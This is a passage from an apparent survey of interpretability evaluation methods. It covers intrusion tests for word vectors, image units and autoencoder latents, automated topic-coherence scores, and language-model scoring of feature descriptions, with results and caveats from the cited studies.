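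For GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the majority found the intruder in 23% of the original dimensions and 68% of the autoencoder's. For another set, word2vec, the figures were 26% and 75%. Chance is 20%, so people did little better than guessing on the original dimensions. But the comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because Subramanian and colleagues had chosen its settings to maximise an automated estimate of coherence.

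Their figures also show that agreement between judges doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. At least two of the three workers agreed on 76% of the items from the original GloVe vectors, compared with the 52% expected from random guessing. The majority was right on just 23% of items, so on more than half of all items at least two workers chose the same wrong word, as with "taxis".

Units in image networks have no top words, so researchers test them with images instead. In a two-alternative forced choice test, the judge sees reference images that show what the unit responds to and must pick which of two new images strongly activates it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as references. People chose correctly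 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the chance rate of 50% with no references. Because guessing is right half the time, a single judge needs nine correct answers out of ten to beat chance at the 5% level.

Borowski and colleagues made the test as easy as they could by choosing new images from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With the most extreme images and photographic references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and larger or newer networks were no easier to understand. For two of the networks, the researchers then drew the new images from around the 99th percentile of activation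 instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. The units that were easiest in the original test were not reliably the easiest in this one. A high score on extreme examples may therefore be poor evidence of how a unit ordinarily behaves.

### Sentence intrusion for autoencoder latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to sparse autoencoders. They used 32-token passages instead of single words because a latent may respond to a phrase or to a word in a particular context.

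Each test item contains four passages that activate a latent and one intruder, which activates some other latent but not this one. The latent's activations are sorted by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles, and all four activating passages come from the same decile. In those four, the tokens on which the latent is active are highlighted. In the intruder, randomly chosen tokens are highlighted, and their number is the average number of highlights in the other four, rounded down. The judge sees the five passages as a numbered list and tries to pick the intruder. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles.

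Human judges took the test on 56 latents from autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top decile. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 then judged the same latents. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude usually scored latents lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose found this reassuring because it suggests that the model was not exploiting convoluted patterns that people can't see. In the version published in 2026, they enlarged the sample to 105 latents and found nearly the same results, with a human accuracy of 64% and a rank correlation of 0.83.

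The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They knew how the items were made and had experience with autoencoder latents, so other people might do worse. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people in their image test, but that may not hold for text. Paulo and Belrose could also remember earlier passages from the same latent, while the language model started fresh each time. They reduced this advantage by shuffling the latents.

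Each latent's human score is also imprecise. People saw only 10 to 20 items per latent, and an accuracy of 65% over 15 items has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The agreement with Claude is good evidence that a model can rank latents much as these two people did, but it doesn't show that any particular latent's score is accurate.

Intrusion tests need a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller language model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores agreed least with the human ones. Even a strong model can fail if the test is set up badly. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of protein examples with known answers. Its accuracy was 17%, no better than guessing, when it could write only 16 tokens per answer, and 97% when it could write 512. Without these controls, they might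 have concluded that the latents were meaningless.

### What weak activations contain

Because each item uses activations of similar strength, the test can measure how interpretable a latent is when it is only weakly active. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, though still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, those with overall scores above 80%, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile. Weak activations therefore carry some meaning, but many latents are harder to interpret from their weak activations than from their top examples.

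In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the same latent, but four come from one decile and the intruder comes from another. If the latent represents a single on/off feature, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and accuracy should be near the chance rate of 20%. If it represents something that varies in degree, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles should be easy to tell apart, and accuracy should be the same whether the intruder is the strong example or the weak one.

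The results fit neither pattern. Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 latents. When one passage came from the weakest decile and four came from the strongest, it picked out the weak one 51% of the time. When one strong passage was placed among four weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because a strong example shows the latent's theme clearly, while weak examples vary, so one of the weak ones looks more out of place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents cannot be both on/off and limited to a single meaning. A label based only on the strongest activations could therefore be wrong for many of the weaker ones.

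### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Asking a large language model to judge dozens of items for each of a million latents is expensive. Paulo and Belrose therefore tried a cheaper method, example embedding scoring. A small embedding model converts each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings should have similar vectors. The method then checks whether a new activating passage, q₊, is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones:

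Δ₊ = (average cosine similarity of q₊ to activating passages) − (average cosine similarity of q₊ to non-activating passages)

Suppose a new activating passage has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two other activating passages, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two non-activating ones. The difference between the average similarities, Δ₊, is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. Δ₋ measures how much closer a new non-activating passage is to its own group. The method calculates an AUROC for the latent from many such comparisons.

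The method's scores initially correlated poorly with human intrusion scores, at 0.48 compared with 0.84 for a language-model judge. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a standard embedding model doesn't take the highlighting into account and so compares whole passages, even though the latent may depend on a single token. For the published version, they trained a larger embedding model on examples from about 300 latents of a different network. The correlation with human scores rose to 0.78, close to the 0.75 they report for a language-model judge in the same comparison.

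The 300 training latents were chosen for their high scores on tests based on written descriptions, so the embedding model may have learned those tests' criteria for a good latent. Its scores correlated more strongly with one of those tests (0.87) than with human judgement.

### Topics made of autoencoder features

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, brought the test back to topic models. Their mechanistic topic models count how often each autoencoder latent is strongly active in a document, instead of counting words. A topic is a set of weighted latents, shown to readers as a list of short descriptions. For each test item, they mixed five of a topic's descriptions with one from another topic and asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to find the intruder. They ran 25 trials per topic on eight data sets.

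The table compares standard LDA with the version that uses latents.

| Data set | LDA on words | LDA on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Summaries of US bills | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Business reviews | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| News articles | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Emotional Reddit comments | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Poems | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Creative stories | 0.79 | 0.80 |

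The latents have the largest advantage on Reddit comments, which are very short, and poems, whose themes are abstract. Word counts should be least informative for these texts. But the two columns aren't fully comparable, because the judge reads single words in one case and phrases describing each latent in the other. *Word Equations* (2020) reports that giving people a dimension's label as a hint significantly improved their accuracy at word intrusion, so extra wording can make the same task easier. The descriptions may also be inaccurate, and the judge never sees the text that activates the latents. The test therefore measures whether the descriptions in a topic fit together, and only indirectly whether the latents do.

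### How the choice of intruder changes the score

Most versions of the test choose intruders at random from items that belong elsewhere, which usually makes them easy to spot. Suppose a latent is active only on passages about dogs. A passage about tax law would stand out, but it would stand out just as much if the latent covered all pets or all animals. The test can therefore detect that the passages have something in common, but not how specific it is. A passage about cats would test this better. However, closely related intruders can make a good entry look bad, as with CTM's correlated topics. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies that choose intruders differently.

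For technical data with specialist vocabulary, the score depends on what the judge knows as well as on the dictionary. *SEMIE* (2021) includes an item with the words "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki" and "kia". The intruder is "crumbled", but someone who doesn't know that the Spectra is a Kia car might choose "spectra". In early trials, Chang and colleagues found that their items required too much encyclopedic knowledge, so they removed all proper nouns before fitting their models. This made the test fairer to the workers but excluded any topic built around names.

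### Shared surface tokens

Highlighting can reveal the intruder. Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" in any sense. Four passages would have "bank" highlighted and the intruder would have a random word highlighted, so a judge could answer without reading the passages. The latent would get a perfect score even though it mixes riverbanks with financial banks.

Jedryszek and Crook tested for this in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which are analogous to tokens in text. Each item showed four stretches of protein that activated a latent and one that did not, with the relevant amino acids highlighted. Claude was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials on 141 latents, while a simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3%. Claude reached 50% accuracy on 17 latents, and the rule also did so on 16 of them.

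The prompt told Claude to start with the identity of the amino acids, which may have encouraged this result. A latent that responds to one amino acid is also a legitimate feature. But the test gave little evidence that the judge recognised anything about the amino acid's context, such as whether it was part of a binding site. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same amino acid highlighted. The equivalent for text would be a passage that contains "bank" but does not activate the latent.

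The 50% requirement was strict, since 13 correct answers out of 40, or 33%, would beat chance at the 5% significance level. One latent scored only 42% but was more active at known zinc-binding sites, as its written description predicted.

Randomly placed highlights may give judges another clue, because they can fall on words that no meaningful latent would single out. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a similar flaw in a test that uses written descriptions: a rule that only counted the highlighted tokens could beat the language-model judges. A tester can check for such shortcuts by running simple rules on the same items, as Jedryszek and Crook did.

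### Incomplete and unused features

An intrusion test samples only items that activate a latent or rank high in a topic, so it can't detect items that the latent or topic wrongly leaves out. It can therefore miss feature absorption. The "starts with S" latent that failed to fire on "short" could score perfectly, because every activating passage the judge saw would contain a highlighted word beginning with S.

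A coherent entry can also be irrelevant to what the dictionary is meant to describe. The bland model that Bhatia and colleagues built had topics such as "river", "creek", "lake" and "dam". It scored higher than LDA on an automated measure of coherence, but its topics described the documents poorly. Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a model they had not designed to fail. On Wikipedia articles, a neural topic model called D-VAE had the highest intrusion score, 0.91, compared with 0.77 for LDA. When GPT-4.1 judged which model's topics better described an article, the resulting ratings implied that it would prefer LDA's word lists to D-VAE's about 83% of the time.

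The same can happen with an autoencoder. The Arabic-script latent would be easy to recognise and would score close to 100% whether or not the language model used it, because the judge sees only the texts that activate it.

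## Automated coherence scores for topics

Intrusion tests are slow and expensive because they need human judges. Someone developing a topic model may want to compare hundreds of versions and can't recruit a panel for each. Held-out likelihood can be calculated without judges, but Chang and colleagues had shown that it can be higher for models whose topics people find harder to interpret. Developers therefore wanted a score that a computer could calculate from word counts and that would still match human judgements. The coherence scores they adopted assume that words with a common theme tend to appear near each other in ordinary text.

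### Normalized pointwise mutual information

The standard score is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words, it is

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂))] / (−log P(w₁, w₂))

The evaluator estimates the probabilities by sliding a window, often ten words long, through a large collection of text called the reference corpus. P(w₁) is the share of windows that contain w₁, and P(w₁, w₂) is the share that contain both words. The numerator, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often the two words share a window with how often they would by chance. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Words that never appear apart score 1, independent words score 0, and words that never appear together score −1.

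Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.01 each and a joint probability of 0.001. They appear together ten times as often as chance would predict, and their NPMI is log 10 / log 1,000, or 0.33. Two rarer words with probabilities of 0.0001 each and a joint probability of 0.00008 appear together 8,000 times as often as chance would predict, and their NPMI is 0.95.

The rare pair scores higher partly because its words are more closely linked. A window that contains one of them also contains the other 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the common pair. But rarity also raises the score by itself. If the rare pair's joint probability fell to 0.00001, its words would appear together in only 10% of the windows that contain either given word, the same as for the common pair, and it would still score 0.60. A topic made of jargon can therefore outscore an everyday topic whose words are just as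 closely linked.

A topic's score is usually the average over all pairs of its top words, so ten top words give 45 pairs. The number of top words, the reference corpus and the window size all affect the result. A narrow window favours words that belong to the same phrases, while a window as long as the document favours words that share a subject. An NPMI score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports all three.

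### UMass and C_v

UMass, which Mimno and colleagues proposed in 2011, replaces PMI with the logarithm of a conditional probability:

log[P(w₁, w₂) / P(w₁)]

w₁ is the higher-ranked word in the topic. The original version counts whole documents in the collection the topic model was fitted to, so it needs no outside corpus. Scores are normally negative, and those closer to zero are better. The common pair above scores log 0.1, or −2.30, and the rare pair scores log 0.8, or −0.22. If 10% of the documents containing w₁ also contained the other word in both pairs, both would score −2.30, however rare their words.

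C_v came out of a systematic comparison of coherence scores by Röder, Both and Hinneburg, in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*. It typically uses a window of 110 words and gives credit for indirect links. Suppose a topic's top words are "violin", "trumpet" and "orchestra". The NPMI is 0.1 for "violin" and "trumpet", and 0.6 for each of them with "orchestra". Every word gets a list of its NPMI values with all the top words, counting 1 for itself:

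- violin: (1, 0.1, 0.6)
- trumpet: (0.1, 1, 0.6)
- orchestra: (0.6, 0.6, 1)

Adding these lists gives the topic's list, (1.7, 1.7, 2.2). C_v, the average cosine similarity between each word's list and the topic's list, is (0.84 + 0.84 + 0.99)/3, or 0.89. The average NPMI is only 0.43. The two instruments rarely appear together, but C_v still counts them as related because they both appear with "orchestra".

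### The validation on classical models

*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) was largely the basis for later use of these scores. It reused the topics from the intrusion study by Chang and colleagues, who had fitted three kinds of model, each in three sizes, to Wikipedia and to the *New York Times*. Crowdworkers rated on a three-point scale how well each topic's words belonged together, and each topic received an average of 8.4 ratings.

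Lau and colleagues found that NPMI, averaged over all the topics in a model, correlated with the human ratings at 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.98 on the *Times*. Its correlations with word-intrusion accuracy were 0.93 and 0.87. A score similar to UMass did about as well, but unnormalized PMI correlated with the Wikipedia ratings at only 0.49.

These correlations are high, but each comes from only nine models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the nine models as independent when there were only three kinds.

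Automated scores agreed less closely with human judgments on individual topics. Lau and colleagues trained a program to find intruders from co-occurrence statistics, and its results correlated with human accuracy at about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people. The study therefore gives good reason to use automated scores to rank models like these three, but less reason to rely on them when deciding which topics to trust.

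### A test on neural topic models

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed that their model produced more coherent topics than an existing one, and 26 used NPMI as evidence, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Only ten papers clearly named their reference corpus, and several used a document-wide window, which nobody had checked against human judgement for NPMI. Only five had tuned all the models they compared.

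The researchers then ran the missing comparison on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They fitted three models with 50 topics each: LDA, the related neural model D-VAE, and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM), which builds its topics from word embeddings. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic by word intrusion, and at least 15 rated on a three-point scale how related its words were. The researchers chose 15 after calculating that the eight judges used in earlier studies were too few to detect typical differences between models.

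D-VAE had the highest NPMI scores by a clear margin, and LDA was second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of a topic's top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. The human evaluations had no clear winner. D-VAE did better on intrusion and LDA did better on ratings, but the models were close on both, with average intrusion accuracy always between 0.7 and 0.8 and average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8.

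For individual topics, the rank correlation between automated and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the score, task and reference corpus. Scores based on Wikipedia counts generally agreed best with human scores, even for topics from the *Times*. Lau and colleagues had usually found the best results when the reference corpus matched the source of the topics, so their advice on choosing a reference corpus also did not hold here.

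Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often an automated score would mislead someone choosing a model. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the 150 for a corpus, treated each set as the output of a different model, and tested for a significant difference in both the automated and the human scores. Between 19% and 48% of the significant differences in automated scores had no counterpart in the human scores.

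The opposite error was also common. When NPMI showed no significant difference between two sets of Wikipedia topics, the human scores showed one in more than 70% of cases. This is partly because the human test had at least 15 scores for every topic, while NPMI gives only one.

### Why obscure topics score well

One D-VAE topic from the *Times* included "inc", "6mo", "earns", "otc" and "nyse". These financial abbreviations often appear together in the newspaper, so the topic had an NPMI of 0.56. But people gave it an average rating of only 1.60 out of 3. Another topic consisted of "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals", "welfare", "uninsured" and "patients". Its average rating was 2.80, and 96% of judges found its intruder, yet its NPMI was 0.13. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that such words may be related without often appearing within ten words of each other.

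Topics with higher automated scores tended to contain words that fewer judges knew (a correlation of −0.29). Judges reported knowing the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% for D-VAE. When the researchers excluded answers from judges who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, which suggests that many of its topics were sensible but too specialised for the judges.

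Unfamiliar words explain only part of the mismatch, since the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models after the correction for these words. The human tests also had problems. For example, only 23% of judges found the intruder in an LDA topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", even though the topic accurately described the newspaper's property listings.

Hoyle and colleagues had also suspected that models using word embeddings would have an unfair advantage, because embeddings capture much the same co-occurrence statistics as NPMI. Their results don't support this. ETM, the only one of the three models built on embeddings, had the lowest NPMI.

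The broader mistake was to validate a proxy on one generation of models and then use it to rank another. NPMI's bias toward rare words does little harm when every model produces topics of similar breadth, as the classical models probably did, but it can determine the ranking when a new model produces much narrower topics. Keeping whichever version has the highest NPMI makes this worse, because it selects for anything that raises the score, including rare words. Some neural models had also reached NPMI values well above those in the original validation, so nobody knew whether further increases still meant better topics.

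### Labelling topics and applying the labels

*Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (Doogan and Buntine, 2021) proposes testing topic models the way researchers use them. A social scientist typically reads a topic's top words, its most representative documents or both, then names the topic. Some earlier studies had asked people whether they could label a topic. Doogan and Buntine argue that having people label it is more informative, because people are poor at predicting their own performance.

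One study used tweets about Australian politics, which are full of slang and local references. Four experts labelled topics from lists of ten words, or wrote "NA" if they could find no label. The study recorded how many experts could label each topic and how often their labels agreed. For 60 topics from each of two models, two experts also read the top 30 tweets, labelled each tweet, and then named the collection as a whole. These tasks ranked the models and topics differently from coherence scores, so relying on coherence could lead to choosing the wrong model or the wrong number of topics. The tasks are realistic but require many hours of expert work.

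Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a cheaper procedure that ordinary crowdworkers or a language model can follow. It has three steps:

- **Label:** the judge reads 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and writes a name for the category.
- **Fit:** the judge rates how well seven further documents fit that category, from 1 to 5. The documents range from ones the model links strongly to the topic to one it hardly links at all.
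- **Rank:** the judge puts those seven documents in order of how well they represent the category.

A topic scores well if the judge ranks documents in the same order as the model. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of document pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With seven documents there are 21 pairs, so if 17 match and four are reversed, τ is 13/21, or 0.62. The judge must apply the topic's label to new documents, so a coherent word list is not enough for a good score.

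The study compared LDA with two newer methods: a neural model that uses contextual document embeddings, and BERTopic, which clusters document embeddings and then extracts keywords for each cluster. Crowdworkers judged eight topics per method from Wikipedia articles and eight from summaries of US bills. The table shows how well the workers agreed, measured by Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

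| Source of the topics | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, rank | Bills, fit | Bills, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Neural model with document embeddings | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Existing Wikipedia categories | 0.80 | 0.86 | – | – |

People agreed well when the documents came from Wikipedia's own categories, so the instructions were clear enough, and low agreement probably reflects unclear topics or difficult texts. Agreement varied widely between topics, and Hoyle and colleagues caution against using it to rank models. On Wikipedia, however, agreement among people and τ between people and the models both put LDA first and BERTopic last. For several BERTopic topics, τ was negative. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that LDA, by then more than 20 years old, does at least as well as its modern competitors. With only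 eight topics per method, the results are better evidence that the newer methods aren't much better than LDA than that LDA is actually better.

### Language models as judges

The same study tested whether a language model could replace one of the crowdworkers. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person's answers or the language model's are closer to everyone else's. Each person had judged only one topic, so the researchers combined several people's answers into composite judges.

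On individual documents, the four larger language models had a 0.52 to 0.71 probability of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen person. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a probability of only 0.22 on the Wikipedia fit task. The test for whether a language model is an adequate substitute for a person also includes a small margin in the model's favor, because the model is cheaper.

Ranking whole topics by quality was harder. NPMI was useless for this. Its correlation with the human rankings was between −0.18 and 0.01, compared with 0.19 to 0.51 for the larger language models. People didn't agree much with each other either. One person's ranking correlated with the others' at 0.34 to 0.41 on Wikipedia and only 0.09 to 0.18 on the bills, so the human rankings of the bills were too noisy to show whether a proxy was any good. The researchers had also developed their prompts using Wikipedia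 data, which may have made the language models look better there.

In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) have a language model list keywords for a document, then compare them with the words that the topic model ranks highest for that document. The simplest score is the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the combined length of the lists. Two lists of five words with three in common score 0.3, and identical lists score 0.5. Other versions give credit for synonyms or similar meanings.

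This approach tests topics and their assignment to documents together. That matters because Yang and colleagues found that the models with the best NPMI often didn't produce the most useful topic proportions for classifying documents. However, a model can produce suitable words for each document even if its topics mix several themes, so agreement on keywords doesn't guarantee that each topic is coherent.

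### Results on specialist text

Coherence scores may be even less dependable outside news and encyclopedias. In *Similar but Not Redundant*, Denley, Nicol and Chantler (2026) fitted 90 BERTopic models to each of three specialist collections. They compared the usual scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o's ratings of how related each topic's words are, and with the model's accuracy at word intrusion. The table shows the rank correlations.

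| Score and judgement | Laser patents | Court cases | Photon-detector patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI, rating | 0.55 | −0.34 | 0.23 |
| NPMI, intrusion | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| C_v, rating | 0.47 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| C_v, intrusion | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| UMass, rating | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| UMass, intrusion | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Someone who chose the model with the highest NPMI would tend to get better-rated topics from the laser patents and worse-rated ones from the court cases. Without a judge, they could not tell whether the same choice would improve or worsen the ratings for their own collection.

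UMass may be less dependable than it looks here. The models had between 20 and 320 topics, and UMass and both of GPT-4o's judgements tended to fall as the number of topics grew. That shared trend could produce a correlation even if UMass were poor at comparing models of the same size. The comparison may also be unfair to C_v, because Denley and colleagues tuned every model partly to maximise it. They don't make a firm claim for UMass, and Hoyle and colleagues found in 2021 that it correlated poorly with human judgements.

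*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compares C_v coherence with human judgments for six kinds of topic model, fitted to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Five philosophy students took a word intrusion test with five words per item. Top2Vec, which clusters document embeddings, had the highest C_v at every size, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest intrusion accuracy, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest intrusion accuracy, 90%.

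Some of that gap could come from the choice of intruders. BERTopic and Top2Vec tended to get intruders that were less similar to the topic's words, which should have made their items easier. Adjusting for this did not change the overall ranking. The confidence intervals were wide, so the exact order of the six methods is uncertain. Because the students had relevant training, unfamiliar vocabulary is a less likely explanation for their results than it was for the crowdworkers' results.

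A model can also have a high average coherence score because it repeats one coherent topic many times. Researchers therefore often report topic diversity, which is the number of distinct words in all the topics' top-word lists divided by the total number of entries in those lists. For example, 50 topics with ten top words each have 500 entries, and if those entries contain 400 distinct words, diversity is 0.8.

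Prouteau and colleagues devised a human counterpart in which judges see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this test, in line with its near-perfect diversity. Its topics were easy to tell apart, but the intruders within them were hard to find, so a single measure of quality would have missed one of these facts.

### When readers interpret topics differently

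Replacing word counts with a language model's rating doesn't solve every problem. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025), 36 people each interpreted five topics drawn from research papers on language processing, US Senate speeches or programmers' questions about software design. They labeled each topic, explained their reasoning, and scored their agreement with ten statements, such as that the words had a connected meaning or that other people would interpret them similarly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rated how related the words in each topic were.

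Given a description of the data, the language model rated four of the five Senate topics "very related". People's responses to those four differed greatly from topic to topic. Reliability, which is near 1 when people give similar answers, was 0.96 for a topic about student loans but only 0.45 for one about freedom, religion and Cuba. Across all 15 topics, the model's ratings did not correlate statistically significantly with people's agreement with any of the statements.

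The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the language model rated only how related the words were, while most of the statements concerned other things. But one statement was also about almost the same thing, and agreement with it did not rise with the ratings either. A stronger model might do better, and the three-point scale makes it hard to distinguish topics.

People's explanations of topics show how much a single rating can miss. A topic containing "lock", "thread" and "transaction" reminded one person of a university course on operating systems and another of managing databases. A topic about Russia and Europe came from speeches made between 2015 and 2017, but one reader in 2024 thought it was about the war then under way in Ukraine. Hingmire and colleagues found that people tend to focus on a few words that stand out to them and then interpret the rest to fit those words.

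They therefore reject the idea that a good topic must lead everyone to the same label, though Doogan and Buntine had treated such agreement as one possible sign of interpretability. Software developers and managers may reasonably read the same topic differently. But disagreement can also indicate a poor topic. Hoyle and colleagues found in their ProxAnn study that topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. They acknowledge that their language-model judge can't detect such disagreement, because it stands in for only one person.

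## Scoring a feature by its written description

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to describe what each one responds to, and they use these descriptions to grade the latents. If a description is accurate, a second model that reads it should predict when the latent is active on new text. The accuracy of those predictions is the autointerpretability score.

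### From activating text to simulation scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for single neurons. Later work on autoencoders kept its four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the neuron or latent is active.
2. Show some of the activating passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
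3. Give the description and some test passages to a second model, the scorer, which predicts the activity.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity.

In the original version, called simulation scoring, GPT-4 filled both roles. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Suppose a neuron's true activations on "They had to retreat quickly" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. A scorer that predicts 10 for "retreat" and 0 for the other words gets a correlation of 0.97. If it puts the 10 on "had" instead, the correlation is −0.32.

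Bills and colleagues scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

The test passages were half top-activating and half random, a mix known as top-and-random sampling. This saves money, because a random sample would contain few activations, but it also lets a scorer do well just by telling the two kinds of passage apart. For 400 of these neurons, Chen scored a predictor that was given each passage's average activation but not its tokens. This predictor averaged 0.29, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.16.

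### Cheaper tests of a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the pipeline to autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded activity over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages per latent. Each passage was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200. In the dictionaries of 131,000 latents they used for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, an average of 15% of latents never fired in the sample, so the explainer had nothing to describe for them.

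Scoring by simulation takes far more computation than writing the descriptions, so Paulo and colleagues devised tests that need less. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of passage, even if it doesn't identify the right token, and on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens, even if it is vague about their context.

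One latent was described as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised marked verbs such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because most passages contain such a verb. Fuzzing can also be much easier than simulation. A description of web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of the link would activate the latent.

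Two other tests don't ask the scorer for a verdict. Surprisal scoring measures how much a description helps a language model predict a passage x:

log p(x | description) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

The score is the AUROC for separating activating from non-activating passages by this difference. Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query and ranks passages by their cosine similarity to it, again reporting an AUROC. This method favors passages on the same subject as the description, so it does badly when a latent depends on small words. A description of a latent for conjunctions such as "plus" scored 0.73 with simulation scoring but 0.43 with embedding scoring.

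The table gives the approximate cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B for the first three tests. The last column shows how well each test's scores agreed with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Test | What the scorer does | Cost | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts a strength for every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
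| Detection | Judges whole passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage itself | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compares passage and description | $50 | 0.32 |

With 81 descriptions, each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the order of the top three is not settled. People also rated how well a description accounted for the active tokens in a passage, so their ratings are little evidence of whether it would also fit text where the latent is inactive.

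### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the latent responds to several unrelated things, or that the explainer described a good latent poorly. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to "buffer" and to related strings such as "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer saw only the strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, and the description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, its description included the related strings, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

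For another latent, the wider sample lowered the scores. The strongest examples led to a description of food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance. Because the same latent can score so differently depending on its description, Paulo and Belrose turned to intrusion tests, which don't need one.

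A low score may also be due to a weak scorer. Smaller scorers gave lower scores, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B. The two models' scores were similar on fuzzing and detection, so a weak scorer is a more likely explanation for a low simulation score than for a low fuzzing or detection score. Descriptions assigned to latents at random had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, compared with 0.76 for the real ones.

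A latent may be easier to describe by its effect on the model's output than by the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, but it is hard to describe what the preceding texts have in common, and its detection score was only about 0.6. A description can also score well without explaining what a neuron does. OpenAI noted that a neuron that is active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

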